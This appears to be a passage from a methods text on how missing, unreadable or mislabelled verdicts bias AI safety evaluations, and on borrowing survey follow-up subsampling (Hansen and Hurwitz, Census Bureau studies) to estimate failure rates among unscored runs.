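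The tested system can also affect how often a judge's verdict is readable. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions about medicines in several modes. The judges' verdicts were unreadable 47% to 50% of the time for graph mode, which makes many claims in one answer, and 30% to 35% of the time for linear mode. Dropping the unreadable verdicts gave graph mode the best score, while counting them as "No" gave linear mode the best score.

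### Verdicts that the program misreads

A scoring program can misread verdicts even when it marks few as unreadable. *AMEL*'s first scoring program had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first, so it tended to record hedged answers as "no". A more balanced version changed 1,643 of 75,898 replies from "no" to "yes" and strengthened the main effect from −0.14 to −0.17, while the share of unreadable replies fell only from 8.3% to 7.9%.

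A bug in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* was easier to spot. The program searched the judge's verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as correct. It recorded 190 correct answers, 10 retracted ones and none that were wrong or unclear. The researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts, and 100% accuracy on trivia questions was implausible for such a small model.

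### Answers labelled as refusals

A program can also overstate the number of refusals. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 survey questions about values and opinions in the Middle East and North Africa. To find refusals, they searched for typical phrases and then had a small judge model read the full reply.

Three people checked 500 of the replies labelled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained a substantive answer. Some began with a disclaimer about having no survey data but then gave an estimate. Others began with a refusal to give a personal opinion, then gave a value as a hypothetical example. Others were written as an AI assistant, despite an instruction to answer as a resident of a particular country, but still gave a number.

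Zahraei and colleagues then applied a rule-based screen to all 218,901 replies labelled as refusals, and it flagged 36.5% as probable answers. It flagged 27.6% of the 500 replies that annotators had checked, and the annotators agreed with 89% of those flags. If the 500 replies were a simple random sample, the difference between the two flag rates is too large to be chance, so the 27.2% error rate may be too low for the full data set.

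This kind of error makes a stratum's response rate look lower than it is. Let φ be the apparent response rate and e the share of labelled refusals that contain an answer. If every unscored output is a labelled refusal and the program misses no real ones, then

corrected response rate = φ + e × (1 − φ)

| Apparent response rate | Corrected, 27.2% error | Corrected, 36.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
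| 80% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 40% | 56.3% | 61.9% |

The error is negligible in the first row but large in the last. An evaluator who wants 300 scored outputs would send 750 prompts at a response rate of 40%, but would need only 533 at 56.3%. The evaluator can send fewer prompts only if the labelling improves, because a program that keeps discarding the hedged answers will still score only 40% of the prompts.

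Mislabelled refusals can also change the failure rate. A stratum of 300 prompts might have 120 scored outputs, 24 of them failures, and 180 outputs labelled as refusals. If 27.2% of those labels are wrong, about 49 of the labelled refusals are actually answers. If half of those answers fail the test, the failure rate among scored outputs rises from 20% to 29%. In a safety test that counts refusals as safe, the failure rate for the whole stratum would double from 8% to 16%.

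Labelling errors can also distort comparisons between models. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting the labels reduced the average difference only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, and two models account for the whole drop. The difference fell from 20.5 points to 1.9 for FANAR-1.9B, which tends to write long, hedged replies, and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B.

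The correction strengthened the study's main finding. When models refused sensitive questions, the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers were closer to human survey results than the answers they gave freely were. On a scale from 0 to 1, this advantage grew from 0.025 to 0.030 when Zahraei and colleagues excluded the flagged replies. They suggest that the mislabelled answers had diluted the effect.

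*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* had the opposite problem. Its phrase search found no refusal in 6 of 218 replies to harmful requests, which suggested a failure rate of 2.8%. The researchers read the six replies and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and only one was a real safety failure, which lowers the rate to 0.5%.

### Replacing the judge or adding others

When a judge declines an output, a different judge can grade it, as Haiku did with the medical items that Sonnet declined in the rewording experiment. But the two judges may apply different standards. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten judges and found that the choice of model was the largest source of variation in the verdicts, although the judges were 96.5% accurate on average at marking answers right or wrong.

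Using a second judge only for declined outputs can therefore make two equally reliable agents look different. Suppose each agent has a 20% failure rate by the first judge's standard and 30% by the second's. If the first judge declines 5% of one agent's outputs and 40% of the other's, the combined failure rates are 20.5% and 24%.

Having one new judge grade every output avoids this, but the scores may no longer be comparable with older ones. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of how well models personalise their answers, one replacement judge gave most models lower scores. The ranking of the 11 models stayed similar on one measure (rank correlation 0.91) but changed more on another (0.66).

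*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new judge on a fixed set of outputs from the same field before using it. If its scores are higher or lower than the old judge's but otherwise agree with them, the evaluator can adjust for the difference. If it ranks the outputs differently, the evaluator should rescore the old results. If it can't tell good outputs from bad ones, the evaluator should withhold its scores. The test can't include outputs that the old judge declined to score, because there are no old scores to compare. An adjustment based on the other outputs may not be right for them.

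A panel of judges has a similar problem when one of them declines. Suppose a panel records a failure when at least two of its three judges flag it, and each judge independently detects 80% of failures. The panel then detects 89.6% of failures. If one judge declines and the rule still requires two flags, the detection rate falls to 64%. The figures would differ if the judges tended to make the same mistakes, but the panel would still record fewer failures among the outputs that one judge declines.

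*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares how six judges grade agents' use of tools, with the same set of graded records for all six. About 3.3% of verdicts were still missing after two rounds of retries, and the benchmark excluded them. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing judges, but a failure rate should also cover the outputs that are hard to grade. An evaluator who needs that rate can have people grade a sample of the outputs the judge declined to grade.

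## Following up a sample of the unanswered: the US Annual Survey of Manufactures

Grading only a sample of the declined outputs can be enough if the evaluator picks the sample at random and counts each graded output as representing several ungraded ones. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz described this method in their 1946 paper *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*. Mailing a questionnaire is cheap, but many people never return it. Interviewing people in person gets far more answers but costs much more. They therefore proposed mailing the questionnaire to a large sample and then interviewing a random part of those who didn't reply.

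Unlike post-stratification, a follow-up collects some of the missing answers, so it can also correct the bias that reweighting leaves.

### The estimator and the best follow-up rate

Suppose an evaluator sends n prompts in one stratum. Of these, n₁ yield a score, with a failure rate of s, and n₂ do not. The evaluator follows up a random fraction f of the n₂ unscored outputs and finds that they fail at rate u. The estimated failure rate of the stratum is then

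q = (n₁ × s + n₂ × u) ÷ n

If the evaluator follows up a fraction f of the unscored outputs, each followed-up output counts 1 ÷ f times, or three times if f is a third.

The variance has two parts. In the simplest case worked out by Hidiroglou and Estevao, in *Dealing with Nonresponse using follow-up*, with a large population and a follow-up that always succeeds, it is

V = S² ÷ n + (1 − φ) × S_u² × (1 ÷ f − 1) ÷ n

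Here φ is the response rate in the first round, S² is the variance of the scores in the whole stratum, and S_u² is their variance among the unscored outputs. The first part is the variance the estimate would have if nothing were missing. The second is the extra variance from following up only some of the unscored outputs, and it is zero when f is 1.

To find the best f, let c be the average cost of a prompt in the first round, including any grading, and let d be the cost of one follow-up.

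1. The expected total cost is C = n × (c + (1 − φ) × f × d).
2. As in the derivation of the square-root allocation, V × C does not depend on n, so the f with the smallest product is best for any budget.
3. In that product, one term grows with f and another shrinks with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

f = √( S_u² × c ÷ ((S² − (1 − φ) × S_u²) × d) )

If the result is above 1, the evaluator should follow up everything.

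Hansen and Hurwitz's own example was a survey of 40,000 retail stores. Mailing a questionnaire cost 10 cents, an interview cost $4.10, and processing either kind of answer cost 40 cents. They expected half the stores to reply and assumed that answers varied equally in both halves. So c is 30 cents, d is $4.50 and f is 0.365. To match the precision of 1,000 complete answers, they would mail 1,870 questionnaires and interview 341 of the 935 stores that didn't reply, at a total cost of $2,095. Mailing 1,000 questionnaires and interviewing all 500 nonrespondents would be equally precise but cost $2,550.

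Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that every interview would succeed. According to Hidiroglou and Estevao, if only half succeed, the best follow-up rate in this example rises to 0.528, and the same budget gives a variance about 65% higher. The estimate then also depends on the assumption that stores that refuse the interview resemble those that don't.

*Optimal Sampling Fractions for Two-Phase Sampling for Nonresponse in the Real World*, by Carlson, finds instead that the best follow-up rate stays the same however many follow-ups fail. The results differ because Carlson gives each follow-up answer a weight of only 1 ÷ f, which leaves people who never answer out of the estimate, while Hidiroglou and Estevao make the follow-up answers represent those people too.

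Carlson's example also shows that a follow-up may add little precision. A telephone survey of 2,000 people gets 500 answers for $50,000. Visiting a third of the other 1,500 brings in 250 more, but each of these counts three times, and the unequal weights offset most of the gain. The survey now costs $175,000 and is as precise as 568 equally weighted answers. The follow-up is worth the extra money only if the people who didn't pick up the phone would have answered differently from those who did.

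People who answer only after follow-up sometimes differ from those who answer earlier. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) describes how this large US opinion survey used the method. After ten weeks, 2,171 households had neither answered nor finally refused. The survey randomly selected 1,086 of them, pursued those for about ten more weeks and doubled their weights. The people it then reached were more likely than the earlier respondents to live in large cities, have a college degree and be Democrats.

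A follow-up works best when it changes whatever discouraged people from answering the first time. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states with response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to 1,300 randomly chosen nonrespondents, and more than 90% of them answered.

### Half the nonrespondents in 21 industries

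The US Census Bureau considered the method for its 2017 Economic Census. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018), in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, tested it on data from the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which samples about 50,000 establishments from a list of 328,500. They limited the follow-up sample to smaller, single-location businesses and estimated the total value of the goods these businesses shipped.

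Thompson and colleagues compared three ways to choose which half of the remaining nonrespondents the bureau would pursue after the first reminder. The simplest gave every nonrespondent the same chance of being chosen. The other two favoured industries with low response rates. One tried to equalise response rates across the 21 industries, while the other kept follow-up rates close to one in two but set a minimum response rate for each industry. The researchers simulated each design 5,000 times. A business's chance of answering depended on its industry and on how many reminders it had received, with rates based on the 2010 and 2011 surveys.

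The results below are for an estimator that uses each business's payroll to predict its shipments. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true total, so it includes both bias and variance.

| Follow-up | Bias | Mean squared error, relative to full follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| All nonrespondents | 0.02% | 1.0 |
| Half, equal chances | 0.10% | 4.5 |
| Half, equalising response rates | 0.05% | 2.8 |
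| Half, similar follow-up rates with a minimum response rate | 0.04% | 2.7 |

The optimised designs had about 40% less error than giving every business an equal chance of follow-up. But even the best of them had 2.7 times the mean squared error of following up every business, so its typical error was about 65% larger. Following up half the businesses would have saved roughly half of the $21,000 budget over five rounds of reminders, but would have lowered the response rate from 79% to 69%. Five further rounds added about $4,000 in costs and raised the response rate by one percentage point.

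The simulation shows how much subsampling worsens the estimates, but it can't show the main benefit of a follow-up, because within each industry, whether a business answered was unrelated to how much it shipped. The data were therefore missing at random, and reweighting alone would have been enough. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the low bias. They also warn against applying the results to the survey itself, which uses a different estimator.

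The optimised designs could do worse if nonrespondents differed from respondents. When response rates were estimated from the previous year, the design in the last row followed up every nonrespondent in six industries, some in five and none in ten. One of those ten had no nonrespondents, since all four of its businesses had already answered. In the other nine, no nonrespondent could be selected, so any bias would remain.

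Tam, Holmberg and Wang (2023), in *A note on the optimum allocation of resources*, replace the random subsample with a method that lets interviewers return to every nonrespondent but varies the number of visits. It sorts people into groups with similar chances of answering, then chooses the number of visits per group that minimises the variance for a fixed budget. Like Neyman's rule, it assigns more effort to groups with more variable scores and less to groups where each visit is expensive. They illustrate the method with sheep production on 4,696 Australian farms.

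They object to subsampling because it requires everyone in the follow-up to answer, which is hard to achieve. But their own method assumes from the start that answers are missing at random within each group. If that is true, more visits only make the estimate more precise. If it isn't, the rule may send interviewers to the wrong groups, since it ranks them by variance and cost and has no term for bias. The rule also adds up the chances of success across visits, so three visits with a 30% chance each count as a 90% chance of an answer, although three independent visits would get one only 66% of the time.

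### What an evaluator can follow up

An AI evaluator has an advantage over an interviewer in that some unscored outputs already contain the answer. A person can read and score a transcript that the judge model declined to grade, or a complete reply in the wrong format, so almost every such follow-up will produce a score. The person should also grade some transcripts that the judge scored, to check that both apply the same standard.

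After a timeout, the evaluator can rerun the task with a longer limit or continue the original run if the software saved its state. Either result shows how the system performs with more time than it had in the main test. If the product will have the same time limit as the test, the timeout may itself count as a result and need no follow-up.

When the provider's filter blocks a run, there is no answer to read, and sending the prompt again usually produces another block. Survey statisticians have a similar problem with people who never answer, whom Rao (1986), in *Ratio estimation with subsampling the nonrespondents*, calls the "Hard-Core". The evaluator can follow up a block only if the provider agrees to lift the filter. A small follow-up sample helps because the provider may be more willing to do so for 60 runs than for 3,000.

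### Sixty of the 180 unscored security runs

In the invented agent test, 120 of the 300 security runs yielded a score, and 24 of those were failures. Suppose the provider's filter stopped the other 180, and the evaluator wants to know the failure rate of the underlying agent. The evaluator picks 60 of the 180 at random, and the provider lifts the filter for them. The evaluator restores each run to the step where the filter stopped it and lets the agent continue. Thirty of the 60 end in failure.

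Each of these 60 runs represents three, so the estimated number of failures is 24 + 3 × 30 = 114. That is 38% of the 300 security runs, compared with 20% of the scored runs. The overall failure rate becomes 0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.10 × 38% = 5.5%, up from 3.7%.

An evaluator could also have reached 5.5% by separating the security tasks that inspect a network from those that change its settings, as described earlier. But that would have required knowing which feature of the tasks explained the missing scores. The follow-up gives the same estimate without that knowledge.

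The first part of the variance formula is 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 300 = 0.00079 and the second is 0.6 × 0.25 × (3 − 1) ÷ 300 = 0.00100, so the standard error for the security stratum is 4.2 percentage points. Adding the other two strata gives an overall standard error of 0.49 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 6.5%. The interval before the follow-up was 2.8% to 4.6%, which does not include 5.5%.

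The next table shows how the precision depends on the size of the follow-up, if half of the followed-up runs fail each time:

| Security runs followed up | Failures found | Overall estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5% | 0.74 points |
| 60 | 30 | 5.5% | 0.49 points |
| 180 | 90 | 5.5% | 0.38 points |

Even 20 runs would be enough to cast serious doubt on the original 3.7%. By the formula for f, following up a third of the unscored runs is the best use of the budget if each follow-up costs about 26 times as much as a first run. If a follow-up costs ten times as much, the evaluator should follow up 54%, or 97 runs.

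The estimate is less certain if some follow-up runs also don't reach the tested decision. If only 30 of the 60 do, and 15 of those are failures, the estimate is still 5.5%, but its standard error rises to 0.63 points. It also depends on the assumption that the other 30 would have failed half the time. Without that assumption, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.0% to 7.0%, before allowing for chance. With no follow-up at all, the range would be 2.5% to 8.5%.

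These figures still assume that outputs are missing at random in the other two strata, where 162 runs have no score. If the 120 unscored runs on customer accounts would have failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, the overall rate would be 6.1%. The evaluator could test the assumption by following up a few of those runs too.

The estimate also depends on the fact that the evaluator continued the stopped runs instead of restarting them. Suppose the agent has a 38% chance of failing any security task, and the filter tends to stop runs that are already going wrong. The stopped runs would have failed 50% of the time if continued, but only 38% would fail if the evaluator restarted the same 60 tasks. Using 38% for the unscored runs gives failure rates of 31% for the stratum and 4.8% for the whole test, both of which are too low.

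### Rerunning until something parses

A simpler policy is to resend the same prompt, with the same settings, until an output can be scored. Suppose a model fails on a prompt 20% of the time, and a filter cuts off half of the failing replies but none of the safe ones. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of a scored failure, an 80% chance of a scored safe reply and a 10% chance of no score. Resending until there is a score gives a failure rate of 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. Dropping the unscored outputs gives the same 11%, but the evaluator can then see that a tenth of the outputs are missing, whereas after retries the response rate appears to be 100%.

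This policy works like post-stratification with a separate stratum for each prompt. Each prompt ends up with one score, whether it produces a scorable reply one time in five or every time. This corrects the bias from prompts that are hard to score, but not the bias that arises when a reply's content determines whether it gets a score.

Similarly, Houseman says in *Statistical Treatment of the Nonresponse Problem* that when interviewers replace a missing household with a nearby one, the substitutes tend to be more like the people who answer than like those who don't. Houseman considered such substitution about equivalent to reweighting the answers afterwards.

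Some retry policies also change the prompt or choose among the results. *IDP-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models protect other people's personal information, includes a questionnaire with 13 statements about privacy. If a model gives no valid rating, the program sends up to 20 altered versions of the prompt, with changes such as scrambled words or odd capitalisation, and keeps the highest valid score. A model that gives a valid rating the first time has no such chance to raise its score.

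Scores that allow several attempts measure something different again. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), one small model solved 8% of a set of base-7 addition problems on the first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. The second figure is useful to someone who can check every answer and discard the wrong ones, but of little use to someone who asks only once.

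Such scores can also change little when unusable outputs rise sharply. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) evaluated several models twice, using a judge model to approve or reject the answers. For one trained model, the share of invalid answers rose from 0.42% to 66.90%, but the share of questions with at least one approved answer in 32 attempts fell by less than three percentage points.

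*AusClinBench* doesn't rerun unreadable replies. Rerunning them could have changed the answers as well as the format, since 8 of 284 results differed when the benchmark ran one model twice under identical settings. A person could recover an answer from two of the six unreadable replies without a rerun, but the evaluator would need a rule for whether to count the model's first answer or its correction.

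Retries are much safer when the failure happens before the model has written anything, as with the API-key errors in *Propensity Inference*. Even then, the repeated run should use the same settings as the original. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) had panels of 50 copies of GPT-5-mini score a short passage over 30 rounds. Each copy saw some of the others' scores. Of the 135 original trials, 23 produced no usable data and four more had long gaps or lacked essential rounds.

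The researchers replaced only those last four. They ran the replacements one after another instead of in batches, and in two of them they allowed each request 180 seconds instead of 60. The longer limit could admit slow replies that the other trials would have lost, and the scores of those replies may differ from the scores of fast ones. Hirota and colleagues note that they can't tell from their checks what the failed requests would have returned.

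The four replacements also can't represent the 23 trials that produced nothing, because the researchers chose them for having partial data. Under Hansen and Hurwitz's method, the researchers would have drawn trials at random from all 27 and rerun them under one longer limit. If they had drawn four, each would have represented 6.75 of the original trials, so a useful estimate would probably have needed a larger sample.
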